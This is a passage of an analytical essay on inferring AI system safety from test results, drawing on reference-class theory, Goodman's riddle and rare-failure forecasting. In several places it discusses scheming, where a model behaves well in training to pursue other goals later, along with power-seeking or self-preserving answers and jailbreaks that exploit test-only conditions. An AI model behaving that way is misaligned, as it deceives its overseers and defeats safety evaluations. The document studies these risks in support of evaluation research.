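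Arvan's argument seems to prove too much if we take it as a reason to distrust test results in general. It would also be a reason to distrust bridges, since infinitely many hypotheses say that a bridge will hold until some later date and then fall. His own remedy has the same problem, because our confidence that deterrence will keep working also comes from its past record.

His argument is stronger when the change depends on something that no test includes, such as real power over humanity. The clean run of 1,000 ruled out many possible dates for a first failure, but tests in which the model has no power don't rule out any hypothesis about what it would do if it had power. If the evaluator thought before such tests that having power was 10% likely to cause a harmful change, the results give her no direct reason to revise that figure. She would need another kind of evidence to do so.

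Some arguments about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, also rely on counting. In one such argument, discussed in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any goal. The conclusion is that there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

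Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that has merely memorised its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore more networks that memorise, and by the same reasoning training should produce one, but networks usually generalise to new data.

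One numerical example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 training problems correctly, and the share of them that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network learned to add. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks that generalise badly, although other researchers had shown that such networks exist, often very close to the good ones, and that training can find them if it explicitly rewards bad generalisation.

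The parody gives equal weight to every complete pattern of answers, a mistake Carnap would have recognised. Under that weighting, the chance of a correct answer to the next problem would still be 1 in 19,999, even after 992 correct answers. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. They think that rejecting it leaves very little reason to worry about scheming.

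In a comment on a draft, Carlsmith said he finds a "hazy" version of the argument more convincing. Its only claim is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless we know why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have used the same reasoning to predict memorisation.

Others have replied that memorisation is an unfair comparison, because researchers worked for years on techniques to prevent it. Those researchers could measure their progress by testing networks on data held back from training, but a schemer would try to do well on that data too. Training can also produce the wrong behaviour when two behaviours fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin,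 the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

The addition example seems to refute the strict counting argument. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind it will produce. But refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is unlikely. To estimate how likely it is, we would need to know what training favours when several sets of goals produce the same behaviour in tests. Belrose and Pope suggest that training disfavours sudden changes of behaviour in response to subtle cues, but they leave most of the case for this to later work.

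### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The formula for a clean run counts every pass equally, but some of the requests that passed were more likely to fail than others. One might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a billion, although both passed when the tester tried them once. She can learn more from the same requests by estimating how likely each one was to fail.

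Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts repeatedly at several levels of randomness. Models with similar scores on a conventional test, which ran each prompt only three times, could have substantially different failure rates over many runs. Broadwater counted both harmful answers and gibberish as failures.

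Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use these differences to predict failures that no test has produced. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and examine how the highest one grows with the number of queries. The highest among 1,000 queries is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches. Among 100,000 queries, it is roughly the level that one in 100,000 reaches, and a test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include one that reaches it.

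To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

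Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce a failure about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who ran each of her 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures, and so had no warning of these higher rates.

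Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small sets of queries to forecast the worst query in larger sets. To save time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling many answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sizes and models they tried.

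Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them missed by less than a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

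In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 when no instructions in the test set had made the model prefer such an answer, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

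The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries. In the experiments, this chance was sometimes high even though no single query had a high elicitation probability.

The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The first is that the straight line continues beyond the test, which ten points can't establish. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, but real deployments can involve billions of queries a day. The second is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could sample queries from past use, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use new models in new ways.

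Later work has made small probabilities easier to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has a model write many partial answers and repeatedly shifts computing budget towards those that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) scores such estimates when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its scoring rule can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and still works when a method returns exactly zero.

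*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeats the forecasting step with 7,725 harmful queries, using 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easier than it may appear, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and the queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. A random split would put paraphrases of nearly every original in both sets.

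*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the agent's behavior easier to forecast instead of changing the forecasting method. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small part for fitting a forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment. The agent learns to behave so that the forecast from the small part predicts its worst case in the large one. This could make extrapolation more reliable, though the tasks in real use must still resemble those in the fitting set.

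*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions. A developer estimating how often a rare failure will happen therefore has to decide which prompts the estimate should cover.

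## Choosing between reference classes

Suppose the next request an assistant receives is in Portuguese and requires a tool. Three pass rates apply to it. The assistant passed 99% of all requests in the main test and 96% of those that required tools. In a separate test of Portuguese requests, it passed 98%. Nobody has tested Portuguese requests that require tools.

Each of these three figures could serve as the major premise of a direct inference, but the conclusions conflict even if all three figures are exactly right. The figures also don't determine the one the evaluator wants, which is the pass rate on Portuguese requests that require tools. If such requests are rare enough, the assistant could pass or fail all of them without noticeably changing the other rates.

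### From Venn to Reichenbach's rule

The logician John Venn described the problem in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*. He wrote that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and people with consumption reach that age at different rates.

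Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rules out the 99% for requests in general, because tool requests and Portuguese requests are both narrower classes. It doesn't settle whether to use 96% or 98%, because neither of the narrower classes contains the other. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach held that we can draw no conclusion in such cases until we have more data about the overlap between the classes.

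That is good advice for an evaluator who can run another test, but some people have to decide without one. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who was arrested at John F. Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He had possibly made eight smuggling trips, and the court had to estimate the total amount of heroin he had carried. A government statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Shonubi was also a toll booth operator, and data on toll booth operators or on smugglers in general would have given different estimates.

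### Why prefer the narrower class

Most writers on direct inference have accepted the preference for narrower classes because it seems obvious. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* argues for it on grounds of accuracy.

To illustrate the argument with the original 1,000 requests, we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and penalise each probability by the square of its distance from the result. An evaluator who gives every request a 99% chance of passing gets a total penalty of 9.90. If she gives routine requests 99.75% and tool requests 96%, the total falls to about 9.68, which is the lowest possible with one probability for each group.

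Thorn proves that the same holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which a person expects to score best by reporting her actual probability. The comparison covers only policies that give the same probability to cases they can't tell apart. Otherwise a lucky guesser who gave 100% to each pass and 0% to each failure would win.

The result depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty were the distance instead of its square, the evaluator would do best by giving every request a 100% chance of passing, which is one reason many people reject that rule. The result also applies to the total score over a whole class, so it doesn't guarantee a better probability for any particular request. It also assumes she knows the frequencies. If she has to estimate each one from only a few cases, the narrower classes can make her less accurate.

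### When the narrow figure is vague

Without some limit, the preference for narrow classes would make direct inference useless. The narrowest class that contains the next request contains only that request, so its pass rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

Kyburg and Teng therefore add a rule about precision. They express what we know about each class as an interval, and two intervals conflict when neither lies inside the other. If they conflict, we use the narrower class. Otherwise, we use the class with the more precise interval.

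The exact 95% interval for the assistant's pass rate is 98.2% to 99.5% for all requests and 92.3% to 98.3% for tool requests. These intervals overlap slightly, but neither contains the other, so the evaluator should use the interval for tool requests when a request needs a tool. Suppose the test also included ten requests in Welsh and nine passed. The interval for Welsh requests is 55.5% to 99.7%, which contains the whole interval for all requests. It is too wide to show that Welsh requests pass at a different rate, so she should use 98.2% to 99.5% for the next Welsh request.

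If only eight of the ten had passed, the Welsh interval would run from 44% to 97.5%. It would conflict with the general interval and so replace it. One more failure would take her from being nearly certain of a pass to having almost no idea whether to expect one, because the rule has her either ignore the Welsh results or rely on them alone.

Thorn suggests using the broad class to estimate the rate in the narrow one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, in which the share of such officers is either 20% or 30%. Among all the groups of ten that someone could pick from the company with one of those two shares, about 53% have the lower share. Weighting the two possibilities accordingly gives Bill a 24.7% chance of being a non-commissioned officer. (The paper gives 24.85% because of a small slip in the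 arithmetic.)

Like Williams's argument about samples, this calculation relies on the fact that most subsets of a class resemble the whole class. It seems reasonable if the evaluator knows nothing about how the narrow class differs from the rest. But an army doesn't choose a command unit at random, and testers single out Welsh requests because they suspect that language matters. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference* (Wallmann, 2017) argues that both methods can give unreasonable probabilities, and proposes a Bayesian analysis of the data from the narrowest class instead.

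### When neither class contains the other

For the Portuguese request that requires a tool, Kyburg and Teng would take the smallest interval that includes both rates, 96% to 98%. This is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes that the pass rate for requests with both features lies between the other two. If requiring a tool and being in Portuguese each make failure more likely, the pass rate for requests with both features could easily be below 96%.

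Pollock proposed a formula that allows for this. Let *r* and *s* be the pass rates in the two overlapping classes, and *a* the rate in a broader class that contains both. The expected pass rate for cases that belong to both is

*rs*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*)

With 96%, 98% and a base of 99%, the result is about 92%.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. The odds of a pass are 99 to 1 for requests in general, 24 to 1 for tool requests and 49 to 1 for Portuguese ones. Requiring a tool divides the odds by about 4.1, and being in Portuguese divides them by about 2. Dividing 99 by both gives odds of about 11.9 to 1, or a pass rate of about 92%. The formula always gives a combined rate lower than both individual rates when both are below the base rate, and higher than both when both are above it.

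Pollock gives the example of Bernard, who tests positive for a disease on two unrelated tests. The disease is present in 80% of people who test positive on the first and 75% of those who test positive on the second. Two positive results should make the disease more probable than either alone, but how much more depends on how common the disease is. If half of the people have it, the formula gives a probability of about 92%. If only 1% have it, each positive result is much stronger evidence, and the formula gives 99.9%.

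The calculation assumes that the two features are independent among passes and among failures. This means that failed requests that require tools are as likely to be in Portuguese as failed requests in general, and the same is true of requests that pass. Pollock argues that we may assume this by default because it holds in nearly all the ways that sets with the given rates could overlap.

That default is weak support for a claim about software, because a single fault can affect the two features together. If a tool accepts dates only in the American format, Portuguese requests that use it may fail far more than 8% of the time. If the Portuguese failures all came from idioms in casual conversation, and tool requests rarely contain idioms, the combined pass rate may be close to 96%.

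The choice of baseline also matters. Nobody has tested Portuguese requests that require tools, so the 98% comes entirely from routine requests. It would be fairer to compare that 98% with the 99.75% for routine requests in the main test. The odds of a pass are 49 to 1 in Portuguese and 399 to 1 in the main test, so they are lower in Portuguese by a factor of about 8. Applying the same reduction to the 24 to 1 odds for tool requests gives about 3 to 1, or 75%.

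Thorn objects that Pollock's answers can depend too heavily on the base, which Pollock takes from a very general class. If half of each of two groups own a gun, but only 1% of all objects are gun owners, the formula makes someone who belongs to both groups 99% likely to own one. Thorn's own method uses no base. Applied to the assistant, it considers every pair made up of one tool request and one Portuguese request, and keeps the pairs in which both passed or both failed. The share of these in which both passed is

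(0.96 × 0.98) / (0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.02) ≈ 99.9%

The new request, paired with itself, belongs to this set of pairs. Thorn argues that the set counts as a more specific class than either of the original two, so it should take priority. He supports the method by pointing out that if each of two features makes something more likely than not, having both should make it even more likely.

That principle is plausible when we have no other information. Here it implies that a request with two features that each make failure more common is less likely to fail than an average request, which is hard to believe. Pollock's formula seems better for evaluations, where testers usually know the overall rate and can choose a sensible base.

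| Method | Probability of a pass | Expected failures in 1,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | None without more data | Unknown |
| Kyburg and Teng | 96% to 98% | 20 to 40 |
| Pollock, compared with all requests | 92% | 78 |
| The same odds method, with Portuguese compared with routine requests | 75% | 250 |
| Thorn | 99.9% | 1 |

These methods start from the same test results, but the numbers of failures they predict differ by a factor of about 300. A small test of Portuguese requests that require tools would do more to settle which prediction to use than further argument about the formulas.

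Researchers in machine learning face the same problem when equally accurate models disagree about individuals. Chang and colleagues cite three validated risk scores for coronary heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues propose using Reconcile, an algorithm that Roth and colleagues published in 2022. It finds the cases where two models differ substantially, compares their predictions with the average outcome in those cases, and corrects whichever model is wrong.

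For the assistant, one model might predict from tools alone and give the Portuguese request 96%, while another predicts from language alone and gives it 98%. Because they disagree about Portuguese requests that require tools, someone has to collect results for those requests. This follows Reichenbach's advice, and comparing the models' predictions helps find the overlaps that matter most. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once helps reduce the problem, though statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. A service that receives 100,000 requests could use this approach for common combinations of features, but it would have too few results for rare ones.

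### Whether Bayesians escape the problem

Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide inductive reasoning and decisions, not only theories that identify probability with frequency.

On the classical theory, for instance, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so the answer depends on whether we give equal weights to patterns or to totals, as discussed in the previous section. On propensity theories, a chance belongs to a kind of physical set-up, but the same event can belong to more than one kind, such as "the assistant answers a request" and "the assistant answers a Portuguese request with a tool".

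Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that the request seems to have no single probability of passing, since the figure varies with the class. He dissolves this problem by treating conditional probability as basic, so that the request has one probability of passing given that it requires a tool and another given that it is in Portuguese, and we shouldn't expect it to have a probability that isn't conditional on anything. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains, which is how the evaluator should choose among these probabilities when she decides what to do.

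A Bayesian might reply that she does not need to choose a reference class because she conditions on everything she knows. She knows the request is in Portuguese and requires a tool, so the only probability that matters to her is that of a pass given both facts and all the test results.

This tells her which conditional probability to use, but she still has to estimate its value. One evaluator may think that language and tools affect failures separately, and estimate 92%. Another may think that language makes no difference once a tool is involved, and estimate 96%. Both have conditioned on all the evidence, but they disagree because they started with different beliefs about how closely Portuguese tool requests resemble other tool requests, which is again a disagreement about reference classes.

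Even the preference for a narrower class doesn't follow from conditioning on all the evidence. Suppose someone knows the frequency in a broad class and in a narrower class inside it, and knows that a case belongs to both. Carnap's principle of total evidence requires her to condition on all of this. The resulting probability depends on her prior, and as Thorn points out, the principle doesn't require it to equal the narrower frequency.

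Lewis's Principal Principle would constrain the prior only if the evaluator already had a view about the chance of a pass for such requests. A subjectivist who rejects all such constraints avoids the problem but has no grounds for calling 20% a worse answer than 92%. So conditioning on everything doesn't seem to solve the problem. Still, the Bayesian approach has an advantage over the rules that pick one class, because it lets an evaluator treat two kinds of request as partly similar and learn from the results how similar they are.

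### Narrow classes and small samples

Each feature added to the definition of a reference class makes the class more like the case at hand but leaves fewer results to learn from. If the testers divided the 200 tool requests by five tools and ten languages, they would have 50 groups with an average of four requests each. For a group of four requests that all passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 53%.

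A reference class that is too broad can give a better estimate than the right class when the right class contains few results. Suppose one kind of request fails 4% of the time, while requests in general fail 1% of the time. An evaluator who uses the general rate is wrong by 3 percentage points. If she uses only *n* results for that kind of request, her standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/*n*), which is more than 3 points until *n* reaches about 43. With fewer results, the general rate would typically be closer to the truth.

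She can combine the two in a hierarchical model, which assumes that each group has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around a common average. The results from all the groups show roughly how much the rates vary. The model then moves each group's estimate towards the average, most strongly for groups with few results. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the average counts as *M* extra cases added to the group's own, just as the record of the company's earlier releases counted as about 118 cases. The more alike the groups are, the larger *M* is.

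Suppose the assistant has five tools and the testers tried each on 40 requests. The tools failed 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 times, which is 4% of requests overall. If every tool had the same 4% failure rate, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points by chance alone. The observed standard deviation is 5.2 points, which suggests that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. That gives an *M* of about 21.

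The company then adds a sixth tool, and the testers have time for only five requests with it. All five pass.

| Failures and cases | Group's own failure rate | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 40 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 40 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 in 40 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 5 in 40 | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 3.2% |

If the evaluator looked only at the five passes, she might report a pass rate of 100%. Laplace's rule would give 6/7, or 86%, because it ignores what she knows about the other tools. The hierarchical estimate is 96.8%, slightly above the 96% average for tools. She should still think there is about a 5% chance that the sixth tool fails more than 10% of the time.

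Five tools are too few for a reliable estimate of how much tools vary. If the failures had been distributed as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the same calculation would have given an estimate of zero variation, and the estimate for the sixth tool would have been 4% however many of its five requests passed. A fuller Bayesian analysis avoids that extreme by putting a prior on the amount of variation and averaging over its possible values.

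Pooling also makes the worst group look better, lowering the estimated failure rate for the fifth tool from 12.5% to 9.6%. Over many groups, pooling makes estimates more accurate on average because extreme results are partly luck. But someone deciding whether to withdraw the fifth tool should also look at its own results, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 27%.

The model assumes that the sixth tool is exchangeable with the other five before its results come in. If the first five only look things up and the sixth deletes files, the evaluator has a reason to doubt this, and she may want a different average or a smaller *M*. She has to make the same judgement for Portuguese requests that require tools. If five of these also pass and *M* is again 21, her estimate is 99% when drawn towards the overall pass rate, 94% when drawn towards Pollock's 92%, and 80% when drawn towards the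 75% from the comparison with routine requests. After 200 passes in a row, the three estimates would be 99.9%, 99.3% and 97.6%.

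## Which subsets of an evaluation may be treated separately

The evaluator who used a 96% pass rate to predict the result of a tool request had split the 1,000 test cases into tool requests and routine ones. She could also have split them into the 990 that passed and the 10 that failed. The pass rates of those groups, 100% and 0%, differ far more than those of tool requests and routine ones, but nobody would use them to predict the result of a new request.

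The flaw in this split is surprisingly hard to identify. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defines a reference class as any set that contains the individual in question and for which we have "suitable statistics". We have excellent statistics for the set of passing requests, and most future requests will belong to it.

### Selecting cases without looking at the result

One objection is that we can't tell whether a request belongs to the passing set until we know its result. The mathematician Richard von Mises built this idea into his theory of probability, which defines a probability as the frequency that a property approaches in an endless sequence of trials. He allowed a rule to select part of a sequence only if it decides whether to include each trial without using that trial's result. "Every tenth trial" and "every trial that follows two failures" qualify, but "every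 trial that fails" doesn't. He counted a sequence as random only if no such rule changes the frequency, which means that a gambler can't improve their odds by choosing which trials to bet on.

If we extend this to anything an evaluator can know about a request before the assistant answers, we can treat tool requests separately, but not the requests that the assistant passes. Von Mises didn't make clear which selection rules exist, however. Mathematically, some rule always happens to pick out exactly the failures, even if nobody could state it. The logician Alonzo Church therefore allowed only rules that a computer could carry out.

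In 1939 Jean Ville showed that some sequences of 0s and 1s satisfy the definition even though every initial stretch contains more 0s than 1s, so they don't look random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf proposed a better definition, under which a random sequence must pass every test in a comprehensive family of statistical tests. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes this history.

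These definitions concern infinite sequences. In a test of 1,000 cases with ten failures, Church's condition excludes no subset, because a program can list the ten cases that failed. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten cases from 1,000, so the list takes about 78 bits.

A subset defined by a list of case numbers does no harm, because no future request is on the list. A subset defined by a description that future requests can fit is more troublesome. Suppose the failed requests had ten different lengths, in characters, and no passing request had any of them. Requests of those lengths would then have a pass rate of 0% in the evaluation. Some future requests will also have one of these lengths, which anyone can check before the assistant answers, but we wouldn't expect all of them to fail.

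### Homogeneous classes and causes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed judging a case by the broadest homogeneous class that contains it. A class is homogeneous if no admissible feature divides it into parts with different frequencies, and a feature that does is statistically relevant. The class of all requests is not homogeneous if tool requests really fail more often than other requests. If the day of the week makes no difference to the failure rate, we shouldn't split requests by day.

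A feature can be relevant in a broad class but irrelevant in a narrower one. Chang and colleagues retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club where most attendants but few members were black. A white woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Among everyone in the building, race was statistically relevant to whether someone was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, so race was irrelevant among people without one, because none of them were attendants.

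The same thing could happen with tools. Suppose the database was slow during 12 of the 200 tool requests, and six of those 12 failed. The other 188 had two failures, a rate of about 1%. Tools seemed risky mostly because the database was slow, and an evaluator who knows this can expect the failure rate to fall once engineers fix the database.

Causes therefore help us decide which requests belong in a class, and they suggest when a difference will last. They also give us a reason to ignore the ten unlucky lengths, since we know of no reason why a request of exactly 87 characters would fail more often. But people can invent a plausible cause for almost any difference after seeing it, so a better test is to slow the database down deliberately and see whether failures increase.

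Homogeneity is also impossible to establish from the data. The definition covers every admissible feature, including unrecorded ones. Even a feature that makes no real difference will usually divide a sample into parts with slightly different pass rates.

### Fixing subsets in advance

Suppose an evaluator compares the pass rate in 20 subsets with the pass rate elsewhere, and counts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If none of the 20 features matters and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is

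1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If an evaluator compares pass rates on 100 subsets, using independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is above 99%. If she reports only the differences she found, her readers can't tell how many she looked for.

Searching for the worst subset also exaggerates how bad it is. If the assistant fails 1% of the time on every topic, and the test includes 50 requests on each of 20 topics, there is about an 85% chance that at least one topic has two or more failures. That topic would appear to have a failure rate of at least 4%, but the assistant would still fail only 1% of the time on new requests about it.

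One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a threshold of 0.25% for each keeps the chance of finding any false difference just below 5%. The difference between tool requests and routine ones easily meets this threshold. If the ten failures had fallen at random among the 1,000 requests, the chance of eight or more involving tools would have been about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%.

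The evaluator can also use the first test only to suggest subsets, then check them on fresh cases. Suppose she keeps every subset that differs at the 5% level and tests it again at the same level. If none of the features matters, the chance that any of the 20 differs in both tests is about 5%. The fresh cases also give a fair estimate of the size of the difference, because she didn't use them to choose the subset. The ten unlucky lengths would almost certainly fail this check.

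Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, wants evaluators to write down the claim, the subsets and the decision rule before they open the final set of cases. If the claim fails, they may fall back on a narrower one written down beforehand, but they may not redefine the target around the requests that happened to pass. This addresses the split into 990 passes and 10 failures and subtler versions of it. Reynolds admits that some discretion remains, for instance in judging borderline answers.

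Fixing subsets in advance protects an evaluator from being misled by chance. She still needs another basis for choosing them, and fixing them in advance can't reveal a difference that depends on something the fresh cases share with the old ones.

### Goodman's riddle and "saferous"

Arvan's argument that testing can't show a model to be aligned drew on Nelson Goodman's riddle about which property to generalise. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalisation implies that an emerald first examined after that time will be blue.

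*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) applies the riddle to AI safety. For any condition that holds throughout training but not in deployment, a response is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a system on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones, because the two words describe the same responses until deployment. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, seem to work by introducing such a condition.

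Evaluation has the same ambiguity, since the assistant may pass only while some feature of the test is present. In Reynolds's more everyday example, a model that answers legal questions correctly might be good at legal reasoning, at questions that come with the relevant texts, or at recognising questions from familiar sources. More questions of the same kind may not distinguish between these descriptions.

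Goodman's own answer was that we should generalise from "entrenched" predicates, those that people have often used successfully in past generalisations. This favours "green", which has a long record of such use, over "grue", which has none.

This describes our habits well, but it is hard to apply here for two reasons. "Safe" has a long record for bridges and medicines but a very short one for language models. And a record of successful generalisations is itself a set of past observations, from which we still have to generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a small model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each day brings an input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. After three days, all the survivors have a perfect record. But if every possible function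 was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will give the right answer to a new input on the fourth day, the same rate as chance. As with the equal weighting of patterns that Carnap rejected, past success helps predict future success only if some functions were more common than others to begin with.

The other common answer is simplicity. "Safe" seems simpler than "saferous", whose definition adds a condition. But someone who grew up with "saferous" and a matching word for the reverse would need both words and the condition to define "safe". Ebtekar and colleagues generalise this objection. For any set of prior probabilities, we can design a language that gives the most probable hypotheses the shortest descriptions, so "prefer the simplest" can justify almost any preference.

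They propose accessibility instead, which measures how short a description is for someone who can use all the information already available to her. "The text of *Hamlet*" is a short description for anyone who knows where to find a copy. Suppose we learn that a function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One candidate returns every number unchanged. Another is

*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

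The second candidate fits the same three results but gives 9 for an input of 0. We could have picked the first candidate after seeing a single result, but we had to know all three inputs to write down the second. The 78-bit list of failed cases has the same defect because we could write it only after the test, whereas anyone could have named "tool requests" beforehand.

Accessibility gives a good reason to dismiss a version of saferous that depends on an arbitrary date, but much less reason to dismiss "safe while someone is testing it", which is short and easy to think of. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no realistic method can do much better than an ideal predictor that favours accessible hypotheses, but they don't prove that this predictor will be right. No computer can run the predictor exactly, and they leave applying it to safety for later work.

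*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and claims that dangerous ones are rare in every group. Under its assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, multiplied by a factor for how strongly training might favour them within a group. If that share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Because of this factor, the argument doesn't assume that training is equally likely to produce every predictor in a group. But both numbers need support from outside the test results, because a dangerous predictor may fit the training data as well as a safe one.

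### Describing both ends of an inference

We have to choose a property to generalise, but we can make that choice explicit. Reynolds calls a generalisation from particular observations to particular new cases a projection, and offers a procedure, the projectibility audit, for checking whether the evidence supports it. The audit uses a five-field description of each result, and the table shows these fields for the assistant.

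| Field | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build, connected to a test database | The current build, connected to the live database |
| Population | 1,000 requests that testers chose | Requests that customers send |
| Conditions | Single requests with standard settings | Long conversations with each customer's own settings |
| Outcome | The scorer accepts the answer | The customer's problem is solved |
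| Period | Two weeks before launch | The following year |

The statement "the assistant passes 99% of requests" leaves out all five differences. An evaluator has to show that each difference is harmless or find evidence that covers it. She can't determine from the audit which differences matter, so she still needs knowledge of causes or new observations.

Reynolds illustrates the audit with a hypothetical example, including invented results. A model has scored well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts. A firm in Ontario wants to use a product built on this model to draft research memos, which its lawyers will check. It plans to allow requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and about how much notice an employee should get. The firm tests 200 requests of each kind twice, once normally and once with irrelevant cases inserted near the top of the search results.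 In advance, it sets a limit of 3% on the share of final memos with a serious defect, and rules out any use in which a citation that leads nowhere survives the lawyers' check.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
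| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

A claim counts as supported only if the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is below 3%. The limit for termination clauses is 2.35% with normal results and 3.11% with irrelevant cases added. If the firm had pooled the two kinds of request under normal conditions, it would have found a defect rate of 4.75%, which overstates the rate for termination clauses and understates it for notice periods. Pooling the two termination-clause rows would lower their upper limit to about 1.9%, but the result would be little evidence of how the product performs with irrelevant cases.

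The firm's test replaces the original benchmark as evidence for this use. It doesn't show that the benchmark predicts good memos, because the firm tested only one product. Reynolds distinguishes such replacement from a chain, in which the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next.

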